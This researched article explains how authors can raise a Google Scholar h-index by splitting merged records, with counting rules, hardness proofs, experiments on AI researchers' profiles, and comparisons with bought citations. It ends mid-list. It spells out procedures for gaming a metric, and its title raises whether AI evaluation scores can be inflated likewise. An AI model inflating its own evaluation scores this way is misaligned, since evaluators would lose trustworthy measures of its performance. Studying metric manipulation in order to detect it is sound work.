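# Raising an h-index by splitting merged publication records, and whether AI evaluation scores can be inflated the same way

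## The h-index and what counts as one publication

The h-index is a single number that reflects both how much a researcher has published and how often other people cite it. It is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's records have at least h citations each, where a record is one entry in the researcher's list of publications. Someone whose five records have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four records have at least 4 citations but fewer than five have at least 5. Adding citations to the top record or publishing ten more papers that nobody cites would not change this h-index.

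The h-index counts records, so it depends on what a database treats as one record. Many works exist in more than one version, often a free preprint and a later journal article. If the database lists the versions separately, each may count towards h, but a merged record counts at most once. An author who controls the listing can therefore change their h-index without writing another paper or gaining a citation.

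### Who uses the index, and for what

The physicist Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) for university hiring, promotion and grant awards, where committees have to compare people. He found a flaw in each of the older single-number measures. The total number of papers doesn't measure their impact. A few big hits with many co-authors can inflate the total number of citations, while the average number of citations per paper penalises people who publish a lot. A count of papers with more than, say, 50 citations depends on an arbitrary threshold. The h-index also has a threshold, but the researcher's own citations determine it.

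Hirsch also suggested that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, and about 18 for a full professorship, both "with large error bars". A successful physicist's index would grow by roughly one a year. Hirsch warned that one number gives only a rough picture of a person and that committees should weigh many other factors, above all when they decide on tenure. By Hirsch's growth estimate, a manoeuvre that adds one point to a physicist's index raises it as much as about a year of successful work.

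It is hard to establish how heavily committees rely on the h-index today. The Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), an initiative critical of the misuse of such numbers, says the h-index is commonly used to compare researchers and track their performance over time. DORA's *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024) also cautions that its value differs between databases and that people can game it. The h-index is one of the indicators in a large public database of top-cited scientists. Ioannidis (2026) introduces that database in *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* with the remark that citation metrics are "widely used and misused".

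The better numerical evidence concerns citations in general. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, surveyed faculty at the world's ten highest-ranked universities. Most respondents consider citation counts when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of that group get the counts from Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. After weighting, 92% of the policies use some quantitative measure of research output, but only about 27% mention citations.

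Both findings can be true, since a committee member can look up a candidate's citations whether or not the rules mention them. Anyone who does so on Google Scholar also sees the h-index, because a researcher's profile there lists total citations, the h-index and the i10-index (the number of works with at least ten citations). In *Academia as a d-index measuring contest*, a critical essay on academic rankings, Munger (2026) considers Google Scholar the most-used source of such scores.

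### Why Google Scholar lists one work several times

Google Scholar builds its index from what its software finds on the web, where the same work often appears in several places. *H-Index Manipulation by Merging Articles* (van Bevern, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2014; final version 2016) explains that a journal version and a preprint can enter the index as two different articles. The library of Singapore's National Institute of Education gives its researchers the same explanation and also lists working papers and conference papers as sources. Careless references are another cause. According to *Accuracy*, a tutorial for the citation software Publish or Perish, small differences in an author's name or an article's title can make one article appear more than once.

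A single indexed version of this kind is called an atomic article. A profile's owner can select two or more atomic articles and click "Merge", and Google Scholar then treats them as one publication, called a merged record. The button is meant for combining different versions of the same work, and Google recommends using it on duplicates, but the author decides which articles to merge. De Keijzer and Apt (2013) point out in *The H-index can be easily manipulated* that the button joins articles even if their titles differ, which also makes it possible to merge unrelated papers.

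An author can also reverse a merge. In *h-Index manipulation by undoing merges*, van Bevern, Komusiewicz and colleagues (2020) describe an operation they call extracting, in which the author clicks on the merged record and ticks a box for each atomic article to take out. Extracting one article from a record of two leaves two separate records, and repeating the operation splits a larger record completely.

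As of August 2026, Google Scholar still let authors merge and unmerge articles. Its help page described the "Merge" button and explained how to "unmerge" articles from the list at the bottom of a publication's page. The stated purpose of unmerging was to remove indexed articles that might no longer belong to an entry after an author had substantially edited it.

The same page describes a check that van Bevern and colleagues leave out of their model of splitting. When Google's software identifies two records in a profile as the same article, it displays the citation count beside both but counts them only once in the profile's metrics, and the author sees a crossed-out number. A split can therefore raise the h-index only while the software treats the two versions as different works. That may be the usual case, since the index originally listed the merged versions separately. But Google does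 not state how often it recognises such duplicates later, so a gain calculated from citation counts alone may exceed the one a profile would show.

### Three ways to count the citations of a merged record

When a database merges two versions of a work into one record, it needs a rule for counting that record's citations. Suppose 9 papers cite the preprint, 8 cite the journal version, and 5 of these papers cite both.

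The simplest rule is sumCite, which adds up the citations of all the atomic articles in the record. Here it gives 9 + 8 = 17. De Keijzer and Apt used this rule in their analysis, which represents each article only by its number of citations and so cannot account for papers that cite more than one of the articles.

Under unionCite, each citing article counts once, however many versions of the paper it cites. If 9 articles cite the preprint, 8 cite the journal version, and 5 of these cite both, the count is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12.

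The third rule, fusionCite, also requires knowing who wrote the citing papers and how the author has merged them. It is the sum of two numbers:

- the number of distinct citing articles from outside the author's own profile;
- the number of the author's other records that cite the merged record at least once.

Suppose that one of the 12 citing papers is the journal version, which cites its own preprint, and that two more are the preprint and journal version of a later work by the same author, who has merged those as well. Other people wrote the remaining 9. fusionCite does not count the citation within the record and counts the later work once, which gives 9 + 1 = 10. If other people had written all 12 papers, fusionCite and unionCite would give the same count.

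Van Bevern and colleagues, who introduced both unionCite and fusionCite, consider fusionCite the most natural of the three measures because it treats a merged record as one article both when it cites and when others cite it. But this makes a record's count depend on the rest of the profile. If two versions of a work both cite another of the author's records, they add one citation to it while they are merged and two after they are split. Under sumCite and unionCite, a split does not change any other record's count. This difference largely determines how hard it is to compute the best split.

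The same researchers tested Google Scholar and found that it used unionCite at the time. Google's current help page is consistent with that result. In its example, an author merges a version with 27 citations and a version with 4, and the total is 30 instead of 31. One paper probably cites both versions, and a plain sum would count it twice.

### A split that raises the index and one that lowers it

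Suppose an author has merged the two versions of the work, which have 9 and 8 citations, into one record with 12 citations under unionCite. The author's four other records have 10, 8, 7 and 6 citations. All five records have at least 5 citations and there is no sixth, so h is 5.

The author now extracts the preprint, which leaves six records with 10, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 citations and raises h to 6. An h of 6 requires six records with at least 6 citations each. The merged record had twice that many citations but counted as only one record, and the split uses the surplus to make a second record qualify. The 5 papers that cite both versions also help, because they count once before the split and twice after it. This raises the total across all records from 43 to 48 without any new citations. In the extreme case, the same six papers could cite both versions, and a record with 6 citations would split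 into two records with 6 each.

A second author has five records with 10, 8, 7, 6 and 6 citations, plus a merged record with 6. The two versions in the merged record have 3 citations each, all from different papers. All six records have at least 6 citations, so h is 6. If the author splits the merged record, only five records have at least 6 citations, and h falls to 5.

| Profile | Citations of each record | h |
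|---|---|---|
| First author, versions merged | 12, 10, 8, 7, 6 | 5 |
| First author, versions split | 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 | 6 |
| Second author, versions merged | 10, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Second author, versions split | 10, 8, 7, 6, 6, 3, 3 | 5 |

Whether a split raises h depends on how the citations are distributed across the versions. If the first author's 12 citations had come from one version with 11 and another with 3, where two papers cited both, the split would have left h at 5 because the second version would have fallen short of the 6 citations needed. A split that turns out badly does little harm, since the author can merge the versions again.

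The older practice of dividing one piece of research into several short papers, which van Bevern and colleagues trace back to at least the 1970s, takes some writing and leaves a permanent trail of publications. Splitting a merged record takes a few clicks, and the resulting profile looks like one its owner has never tidied. Van Bevern and colleagues imagine an author who undoes some merges shortly before an evaluation by the dean and, if challenged, can claim to have been too busy to maintain the profile or not to know how it works. They consider this scenario very realistic but report no case where it happened.

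This behaviour is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. How far can an author raise an h-index by changing only what counts as one record, and what obstacles would they face? Can someone raise AI evaluation scores the same way, by changing what counts as one task, model, claim, reasoning step or finding?

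## How the best split is found, and when that is hard

An author who wants to raise an h-index by splitting merged records has to decide which ones to split, and how. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, because 30 merged records of two versions each can be split or kept in more than a billion combinations. Whether a faster method exists depends on how the database counts a merged record's citations and on which kinds of split the author can make.

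### A profile as a partition

Van Bevern and colleagues model a profile as a partition of the author's atomic articles, which puts each article in exactly one group. A group of one is an ordinary record, and a larger group is a merged record. The model also includes a citation graph, in which an arrow runs from each citing article to the article it cites.

The author starts with an existing partition of articles into records and checks whether some finer partition has an h-index of at least a target h. Every group in a finer partition lies inside an old one, so the author may split records but may not join articles from different records. To find the highest achievable index, the author raises the target one point at a time until no finer partition reaches it.

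The model has three operations:

- Atomizing breaks a merged record into all its atomic articles.
- Extracting takes a single atomic article out of a record and leaves the rest merged.
- Dividing breaks a record into two parts, with any articles in either part.

Each operation in this list can achieve more than the one before it. Suppose the target is 6 and no paper cites more than one version of a work. If a merged record has three versions with 6, 3 and 3 citations, atomizing it gives only one record with at least 6 citations. Extracting the first version and leaving the other two merged gives two such records. If a merged record has four versions with 3 citations each, extracting gives at most one such record, but dividing the versions into two pairs gives two.

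Extracting is the only operation Google Scholar offers for splitting a merged record. Authors can atomize a record by extracting repeatedly, and they can produce any division by also using the "Merge" button. For example, they can divide four versions into two pairs by extracting two and merging those two with each other.

An author may prefer to make few changes, both to escape notice and because small changes are easy to reverse. Van Bevern and colleagues therefore study two limits. In the "conservative" variant the author may change at most k merged records, and in the "cautious" variant the author may perform at most k operations. Extracting three articles from one record changes one record but takes three operations. Atomizing a record takes one operation, so the two limits are the same for atomizing. The limit on records closely fits Google Scholar's interface, where an author can tick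 several articles in one record and extract them together.

### Extracting under sumCite and unionCite

If there is no limit, the best extraction for a target h takes four steps:

1. Go through the profile record by record, and through each record article by article.
2. If an article has at least h citations on its own, take it out and list it separately.
3. Leave whatever remains of the record merged.
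4. Count the records that now have at least h citations. If there are h or more of them, the author can reach the target.

The table below applies this to a small profile with an h-index of 5 and a target of 6. Again, no paper cites more than one version of a work.

| Record | Citations of each version | Citations while merged | After extracting without a limit | After one well-chosen extraction |
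|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 2 | 18 | 9, 7, 2 | 9, 9 |
| B | 6, 4 | 10 | 6, 4 | 10 |
| C | 3, 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Records with at least 6 citations | | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The author can reach an h-index of 6 but not 7. For a target of 7, the procedure extracts the versions with 9 and 7 citations from A and leaves B merged. Only four records then have at least 7 citations.

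Splitting record B gained nothing, because B counted towards the target once while it was merged, and afterwards only its version with 6 citations did. The wasted extraction matters only if the author can make a limited number of them. With a limit, the procedure therefore also checks that the remainder of the record has at least h citations before it takes an article out. In the example it extracts the version with 9 citations from A, because the other two versions still have 9 between them, and this single extraction is enough to reach the target. It then stops, since taking out the version with 7 would leave a record with only 2.

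Each extraction that passes both checks adds exactly one record with at least h citations. If the author may make up to k extractions, the procedure stops after k. If the author may change up to k records, the procedure calculates how many qualifying records each merged record could add, then picks the k that add the most.

No better split exists. Taking out an article with fewer than h citations never helps, because the new record also has fewer than h and the old one can only lose citations. An article with at least h citations can always be taken out without harm, because its new record makes up for the old one if the old one drops below h. Under sumCite and unionCite, a split doesn't change the citation count of any other record, so the author can find the best choice for the whole profile by finding the best choice for each record separately.

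The procedure's running time grows linearly with the number of articles and citations. Under unionCite, only the second check needs care, because recounting the remainder's citations from scratch after every extraction would be slow. Van Bevern and colleagues avoid this by keeping a tally, for each citing paper, of how many articles in the record it cites. When an article leaves the record, the program lowers the tallies of only the papers that cite it, and any paper whose tally drops to zero no longer counts for the remainder.

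Atomizing is just as easy. Without a limit, the author atomizes every record that contains at least one article with h or more citations. With a limit, the author chooses the records that give the largest net gain. Van Bevern and colleagues solved 137,626 atomizing and extracting problems within 14 hours on a modest computer, or roughly three per second. An author with no limit on extractions doesn't need a program, since the four steps require only the citation counts.

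### Why dividing is harder

Dividing lets the author choose which articles stay together, which makes the task a packing problem. Suppose an author has ten records with at least 12 citations each, and one merged record of six articles with 24 citations in total, all from different papers. The h-index is 11. To reach 12, the author has to divide the merged record into two groups with exactly 12 citations each. If the six articles have 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 citations, each group can contain a 5, a 4 and a 3. If they have 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3, no division works, even though the total is still 24.

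Six articles are easy to check by hand, but the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every input, and most experts think none exists. The proof rests on a result by de Keijzer and Apt about authors who group their articles from scratch. They started with 3-PARTITION, the NP-hard problem of sorting 3m numbers into m groups with equal sums. They turned the numbers into citation counts and added enough well-cited records that the author reaches the target h-index only if each of the m groups has at least that many citations. The result doesn't depend on very large citation counts.

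Van Bevern and colleagues apply this to splitting by considering a profile whose owner has merged all the articles into one record. Dividing that record is the same as grouping the articles from scratch, so dividing is NP-hard even for an author who changes only one record.

Limiting the number of operations doesn't remove the difficulty either. With three divisions, for example, an author can break one record into four groups. Van Bevern and colleagues show that deciding whether every group can reach the target is as hard as bin packing, which asks whether items of different sizes fit into a fixed number of equal bins. In their proof, each item becomes an article with as many citations as the item's size, and the bin capacity becomes the target. Extra articles with one citation each fill any leftover space.

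These hard cases require a merged record with many articles, which an author who merges only genuine versions of the same work will seldom have. A record of five articles has only 52 possible groupings, and under sumCite and unionCite the author can still treat each record separately, so trying every grouping is quick. Dividing is therefore hard mainly for someone who has first merged many articles, which is closer to manipulation by merging.

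### Why fusionCite makes even simple splits hard

Under fusionCite, splitting one record can give the author's other records more citations, so the author can no longer consider each record separately. Even taking out an article that nobody cites may help, because it then counts as an additional citing article for another record. But a split may also leave the record itself with too few citations to count toward the h-index. If two records cite each other, the author may have to let one drop out of the h-index to raise the other's citation count.

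Van Bevern and colleagues use this conflict to prove that atomizing and extracting are NP-hard under fusionCite. They start from 3-SAT, a classic NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three entries each, such as "x or not y or z", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that each clause has at least one true entry. They convert any such formula into a profile that can reach a certain h-index exactly when such an assignment exists. A fast method for finding the best split would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

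Take a formula with 10 variables and 20 clauses. The target is 10 + 20 = 30, and the author has two kinds of records:

- Each variable has two merged records of three articles each, one for "true" and one for "false". Each record has 28 citations from outside the profile. It also receives one citation from its counterpart while the counterpart is merged, and two once the author has split it.
- Each clause has a single article with 26 citations from outside the profile. It also receives citations from three of the variable records, one for each entry. For the entry "x" this is the "true" record of x, and for "not y" it is the "false" record of y. Each of the three gives one citation while it is merged and two after a split.

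Each variable has a "true" record and a "false" record, and splitting one of them represents setting the variable to that value. Each of these records starts with 29 citations and reaches 30 only if it stays merged while the author splits the other. If the author splits a record, none of its pieces can reach 30. At most one record of each pair can therefore qualify.

A clause article also starts with 29 citations, 26 from outside and one for each of its three entries. Each true entry adds one more, so the article reaches 30 exactly when its clause has a true entry. The author needs 30 records with 30 citations each. At most 10 can come from the variables and at most 20 from the clauses, so the author must split exactly one record for each variable and make every clause true.

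At the start, all 40 records have 29 citations each, which gives an h-index of 29. Deciding whether the author can gain even one point is NP-hard. The construction does not need large merged records or articles that cite each other in a circle.

For an author who may atomize only k records, van Bevern and colleagues give a different proof, based on the problem of finding a clique, which is a set of people in a network who all know one another. They turn each person into a merged record, and each acquaintance between two people into an article that both of their records cite. To look for a clique of four, they set the target h-index at 6 and put three articles in each person's record. An acquaintance article starts with 2 citations, and has 4 after the author atomizes one of the two records and 6 after the author atomizes both. The author needs six such articles with 6 citations each, and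 atomizing four records produces them only if those four people all know one another.

The table sums up the results using two technical terms. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in h if the steep part of the running time depends only on h, not on the size of the profile. If a problem is W[1]-hard in some quantity, experts think no algorithm with this kind of running time exists for that quantity.

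| Operation | sumCite and unionCite | fusionCite |
|---|---|---|
| Atomizing, no limit | Linear time | NP-hard, fixed-parameter tractable in h |
| Atomizing, limited | Linear time | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |
| Extracting, no limit | Linear time | NP-hard |
| Extracting, limited records or operations | Linear time | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |
| Dividing, no limit | NP-hard, fixed-parameter tractable in h | NP-hard |
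| Dividing, limited records | NP-hard, fixed-parameter tractable in h | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |
| Dividing, limited operations | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in the number of operations | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |

In the fusionCite column, W[1]-hardness holds even for the target, the limit and the size of the largest merged record taken together.

### Whether hardness protects real profiles

Van Bevern and colleagues see these results as a qualified recommendation of fusionCite, because it makes manipulation by splitting much harder to compute than Google Scholar's unionCite does. The idea that computational difficulty can protect a procedure from manipulation comes from research on voting. De Keijzer and Apt had already drawn this parallel when they wished for a performance measure that is hard to manipulate.

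Work on citation measures still treats computational hardness as evidence that an index resists manipulation. Yang (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?*, studies the CD index, which rates a paper as more disruptive if the papers that cite it don't also cite its references. Yang treats merged papers as a single paper, much as fusionCite does, and proves that raising the index by merging is NP-hard. From this and similar results, Yang concludes that the CD index is, at least in theory, highly reliable against manipulation, but calls for experiments to test whether the problems are hard in practice.

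In voting, such experiments have counted against the idea that computational hardness prevents manipulation. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, Walsh (2010), also a co-author of the h-index papers, points out that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. He tested two voting rules on random votes, correlated votes and real voting records. Almost all of the many millions of elections were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation.

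Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, add that NP-hardness may not prevent manipulation, because a manipulator may settle for a solution that isn't the best. They also prove that for some ways of rigging an election, even a rough approximation is hard to compute. Their objection to relying on NP-hardness has less force against fusionCite, because in the 3-SAT construction it is hard to raise the h-index by even one point.

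The recommendation's weakness is that real profiles look nothing like that construction, which needs dozens of records that are all exactly one citation short of the target and linked by a precise pattern of self-citations. Van Bevern and colleagues list proofs with more realistic profiles as future work.

A cautious manipulator also has few options to check. A profile with 60 atomic articles allows only 1,830 ways to extract one or two of them, and a computer can work out the h-index for each under any counting rule. Extracting four articles from 170 allows about 34 million ways, which is still manageable. W[1]-hardness means that this number grows quickly as the limit on extractions rises, but someone who wants to stay inconspicuous has no reason to extract many articles.

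Experiments by van Bevern and colleagues are consistent with this. They adapted their simple procedures to fusionCite by updating the citation counts after each split. The adapted procedures may miss the best split, so their results are only a lower bound on how much an author could gain. Even so, the median gain was at most one point lower than under the other two rules.

In one respect, fusionCite strengthens the incentive to split. Once an author has split every record completely, all three rules give the same counts if no article cites itself. Before the split, fusionCite's counts are never higher than unionCite's and are sometimes lower. An author who splits everything therefore gains at least as much under fusionCite as under unionCite, and splitting everything requires no computation.

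The fusionCite measure may be a fairer way to count citations, but the hardness results don't show that it would stop an author with an ordinary profile from raising their h-index by splitting merged records.

### Why splitting is hard to prove

Besides the difficulty of computation, fear of being caught may also hold an author back. Van Bevern and colleagues argue that this fear should deter merging more than splitting, because an author who merges unrelated papers to collect their citations has to explain why articles with visibly different titles share one record. In their earlier study of merging, they found that large gains usually require merges of this kind.

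Splitting leaves two records with similar titles. These are easy to see, but a committee can hardly prove that the author had merged them before and separated them on purpose. The author can blame the duplicates on a neglected profile, as in the scenario of the dean's evaluation.

The excuse is less convincing when the split is selective. In the example profile above, the author reaches an h-index of 6 only by leaving the two versions in record C merged. An untidied profile would list all the versions separately and have an index of 5, the same as before the manipulation. A committee could therefore ask why an author too busy to merge the highly cited versions of one work has merged the little-cited versions of another. A selective split would not prove intent, since people do sometimes tidy only part of their profiles.

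A committee can correct an inflated h-index without proving intent. It can look for duplicates among the records with citation counts near or above the h-index, combine their citations without counting any citing paper twice, and recalculate the index. Van Bevern and colleagues suggest inspecting profiles with a surprisingly large h-index, but a gain of one or two points may not look surprising, so a committee comparing candidates with similar scores would have to check all of them.

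## How much real profiles could gain from splitting

Van Bevern and colleagues ran their splitting procedures on 34 Google Scholar profiles of AI researchers. The articles and citations were real, but a program, rather than the researchers, had merged the records by comparing titles. The results therefore show how much these researchers could have gained by splitting records merged this way.

### The profiles and the simulated merges

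Van Bevern and colleagues had collected the profiles between November 2014 and January 2015 for their earlier study of merging. Five belong to researchers on the 2011 "AI's 10 to Watch" list, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* magazine's list of accomplished young researchers, and seven to researchers on the 2013 list. The other 22 belong to authors at the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The team chose early-career IJCAI authors with 5 to 10 years of activity, 100 to 1,000 citations and an h-index between 8 and 20.

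To decide which articles might be versions of the same work, the program divided the number of words that two titles share by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. The titles matched if the result was at least a threshold t. At t = 1 only titles made up of the same words match, and at t = 0 all titles do. The team's own papers "h-Index manipulation by undoing merges" and "H-index manipulation by merging articles: models, theory, and experiments" share 3 of 11 words, or 0.27. They would match at t = 0.2 but not at t = 0.4, the value the researchers consider most relevant. The researchers found that the program matches very dissimilar articles when t is 0.3 or lower.

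Even t = 0.4 can join different works. "Fast algorithms for graph colouring" and "Fast algorithms for graph matching" share 4 of their 6 distinct words, well above the threshold. If the program merged two such papers, splitting them again would correct the profile rather than manipulate it, so the experiment may overstate what authors could gain. It may also understate the gain, because the program misses versions whose titles changed a lot between preprint and publication.

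An article's title can match several others that don't match one another, so the program also needs a way to choose groups. The team tried four methods, all of which form a group where every pair of titles matches, merge it, and repeat with the remaining articles. To pick each group, the first method favours articles with many matches, the second favours articles with few, the third looks for the largest possible group, and the fourth uses a recursive search. The choice of method made little difference to how many authors could gain. The figures below come from the first method.

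### Who could gain, and how much

The table shows the results for t = 0.4 and unionCite, the counting rule that Google Scholar uses. The average h-index is calculated before any merging.

| Group | Profiles | Average number of articles | Average h-index | Average growth of h per year | Profiles that could gain | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 list | 5 | 170 | 34.8 | 2.53 | 5 | 4 |
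| 2013 list | 7 | 59 | 14.7 | 1.57 | 4 | 1 |
| IJCAI authors | 22 | 46 | 10.4 | 1.24 | 7 | 2 |

Of the 34 researchers, 16 could raise their h-index by splitting. The other 18 could not, so the median gain across all the profiles is zero. Van Bevern and colleagues attribute the most senior group's success to the many citations its members had already accumulated.

Among authors who could gain from splitting, the median gain was equivalent to about a year and a half of work for the 2011 list and the IJCAI authors, and about eight months for the 2013 list. These figures assume that an author's h-index grows at the average rate for their group.

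One IJCAI author could gain 5 points by completely splitting a single merged record. That record already counted once towards the index, so it must have contained at least six articles with enough citations to count towards the higher index. Six well-cited versions of one work would be unusual, so the program may have joined several different papers with similar titles, though the published results don't show whether it did.

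Most authors in the two junior groups who could gain anything needed to change only one or two records, with at most two extractions, to reach their maximum. Members of the 2011 list could still gain from a third and fourth change.

Almost everyone on the 2011 list could gain at every threshold up to 0.6. On the 2013 list, the number who could gain fell steadily as the threshold rose, and it fell faster among the IJCAI authors. Very large gains mostly required a threshold below 0.4, where the program merges articles that an honest author would have kept apart.

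fusionCite lowered the median gain by no more than one point and did not consistently reduce the number of people who could gain. Compared with unionCite, across the thresholds, more authors could gain on the 2011 list, fewer on the 2013 list, and about as many among the IJCAI authors.

### How the 2020 article corrected the experiment

Van Bevern and colleagues had presented an earlier version of the experiment at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2016. It covered 35 profiles, used one method of generating merges and did not test fusionCite. In the 2020 article they list three kinds of errors in it:

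- The code handled the identifiers of articles and groups of articles incorrectly, which produced inconsistent profiles and wrong gains.
- The data for two authors were incomplete.
- The paper did not accurately describe how the program generated the merges.

The researchers write that they have now left out both authors with incomplete data, but the group sizes show only one removal, from eight to seven profiles on the 2013 list.

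The conclusion changed too. In 2016, the team wrote that splitting could raise the h-index by at most two points for the majority of authors, and that this "can mean saving at least a year of work". In 2020, they concluded that most early-career researchers could gain nothing, and that those who could gain would usually gain at most two points. The 2016 statement allows for authors who gain nothing, but a reader would probably conclude from it that a typical author has something to gain, and the corrected results do not support that for early-career researchers. The 2020 abstract still calls small improvements "unfortunately easily achievable", which is true only for authors who can gain at all.

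### What happens in real profiles

The experiment cannot show whether anyone splits records to raise an h-index, or how much authors would gain by undoing merges they had made themselves. Van Bevern and colleagues list a test on real merged profiles as future work. All 34 researchers also work in one field, and a magazine had selected 12 of them for their success.

A small study of real duplicates suggests that the gains may be lower elsewhere. Google Scholar Digest's blog post *Does Dirty Data Affect Google Scholar Citations?* (2016) summarises work by Doğan, Şencan and Tonta on 11 researchers in the information management department of a Turkish university. Of their 499 publications, 69 appeared as more than one record, usually two. When the team combined the duplicates, nobody's h-index changed, so splitting them again would not have raised anyone's h-index either.

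This is probably because one version collects most of the citations. *Benchmarking some Portuguese S&T system research units* (2013), which compares research groups using Google Scholar data, notes this about duplicate entries and concludes that they normally don't change the h-index. Works with two well-cited versions may be more common in AI, where people often cite preprints, but the imprecise title matching could also explain part of the difference between the two results.

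Doğan and colleagues found a larger effect from duplicates among the citing papers. The duplicates accounted for 364 of the 3,079 citations, and removing them lowered the h-index of more than half of the researchers by at least one point. Researchers can remove such duplicates by tidying their own profiles only where they wrote the citing papers.

Profiles also contain errors unrelated to versions. In *Do authors play fair or manipulate Google Scholar h-index?* (2021), Loan, Nasreen and Bashir checked who had written the 21,022 publications listed by 50 leading researchers in library and information science. For 42% of the researchers, the h-index on the profile differed from the one based only on work they had written. Loan and colleagues describe this as manipulation through false authorship claims.

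Some of these errors may be innocent, because Google's software assigns papers to profiles automatically and can confuse people with the same surname. Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar's citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025) describes a professor of education who ranked highly in educational leadership mainly because of papers on nuclear physics. Another scholar topped the same ranking with more than 80,000 citations to a research guide they had only translated. The translator said they had not known about the errors and corrected the profile after the magazine contacted them. Reese Richardson, who studies research malpractice at Northwestern University, told the magazine that some academics clearly do not maintain their profiles, often to their own benefit.

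This makes an author's excuse of a neglected profile more believable when a committee finds two versions of one work. It also means some authors probably benefit from unmerged versions without having split a record. Neither investigation included a check for undone merges, so neither shows how often authors split records on purpose.

### Larger gains from self-citation and bought citations

Splitting makes better use of citations an author already has. Someone willing to create new ones can gain much more.

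Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a postdoctoral researcher in electrical engineering who uploaded ten short documents to a preprint server within two days. In five of them, the researcher was an author of all 37 papers in the reference list. The researcher's Google Scholar h-index was 19 in September 2025. It fell to 13 without self-citations, and to 9 when sources with little or no peer review were also excluded. The 10-point drop can't all be attributed to manipulation, because scientists have good reasons to cite their own work and the stricter count also excluded conferences, where many serious computing papers appear. But even the 6 points from self-citation exceed the largest gain from splitting that van Bevern and colleagues report for any IJCAI author, and the typical gain was much smaller.

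Ibrahim and colleagues used self-citation alone to give an invented researcher a Google Scholar h-index of 19. They used ChatGPT to write 20 articles under the researcher's name and uploaded them to preprint servers. The articles cited only one another and some non-existent papers by the same invented author. Google Scholar indexed even the non-existent papers and gave the profile 380 citations, as many as 20 papers would have if each cited the other 19. One server later deleted the articles, but their citations stayed on Google Scholar.

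The same team also bought 50 citations for the invented researcher. They paid $300 and waited 40 days, according to Techdirt's *Is Your Google Scholar Profile Looking A Bit Empty?*. Richardson (2025) reports in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that by April 2025 another seller was advertising 100 citations for $300. An apparent client of that seller had gone from 135 citations in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, describes packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations in *Citation manipulation is on the rise*. The packages come from paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fake research papers.

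How much bought citations raise an h-index depends on which records receive them. An author with an index of 10 has at least ten records with at least 10 citations each, which provides 100 citations toward a higher index. An index of 14 requires 14 records with at least 14 citations each, or 196 in total. If the profile has at least 14 records, the author needs at most 96 more, so 100 well-placed citations are enough to gain four points. At an index of 35, 100 citations guarantee only one point, because reaching 37 can take as many as 37² − 35² = 144.

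The seller also needs enough citing papers, since each can add only one citation to a given record. Ibrahim and colleagues' 50 citations came from five papers, so no record could have gained more than five. That would be enough to lift several records that were slightly short of the target, but not to make an uncited paper count towards an index of 14.

For some researchers, suspicious citations make up much of the total. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) examined 2,988 papers that five suspicious accounts had uploaded to ResearchGate, a website where scientists share their work. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. The five authors they list as top beneficiaries received 45% to 81% of their ResearchGate citations from these groups, including one who received 224 of 436 that way.

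Such patterns do not prove that the beneficiaries paid. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that sellers may also cite authors who didn't pay, to make a reference list look natural. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a separate case in which the researchers who benefited most denied any involvement and said they had reported the articles to publishers themselves.

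Still, bulk citations leave evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. The five suspicious authors they studied most closely scored between 23 and 45. In a database of scientists with at least 100 citations, a score of 12 was at the 99th percentile. Scopus, a more selective database than Google Scholar, also showed on average 96% fewer citations for the suspicious authors in their peak year, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors without suspicious profiles.

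Neither check would reliably reveal a split, because splitting doesn't change the reference list of any citing paper, and a gain of one or two points could easily look like the ordinary difference between the two databases. Splitting records will usually raise an h-index less than buying citations, but it is free and leaves no fake papers to find.

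## The opposite move: raising an h-index by merging articles

Suppose a researcher has 100 articles, each with one citation from a different paper by someone else. The h-index is 1. If the researcher merges the articles into ten records of ten, each record has 10 citations and the h-index rises to 10. In general, an author with h² articles that have one citation each can raise the index from 1 to h by merging. Van Bevern and colleagues give this example in their study of merging and point out that no higher index is possible with h² citations.

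The corresponding case for splitting is a single record of ten versions with 10 citations each, which gives an h-index of 1 when merged and 10 when fully split. But hardly any work has ten well-cited versions, while it is common for an author to have many little-cited articles, so an author willing to merge unrelated articles has more material to work with.

### One more point is easy to find, but the maximum is not

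De Keijzer and Apt studied authors who may merge any articles they like, with citations added up as in sumCite. They proved that a fast method determines whether any merges would raise the h-index, and finds them if so. They also proved that deciding whether merges can reach a given target is strongly NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard even with small citation counts, although a proposed solution is easy to check. The hardness of dividing merged records also rests on this second result.

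The fast method follows from a lemma about raising the index from h to h + 1. It ignores articles without citations and has three steps:

1. Take the h most-cited articles and leave those with more than h citations as they are.
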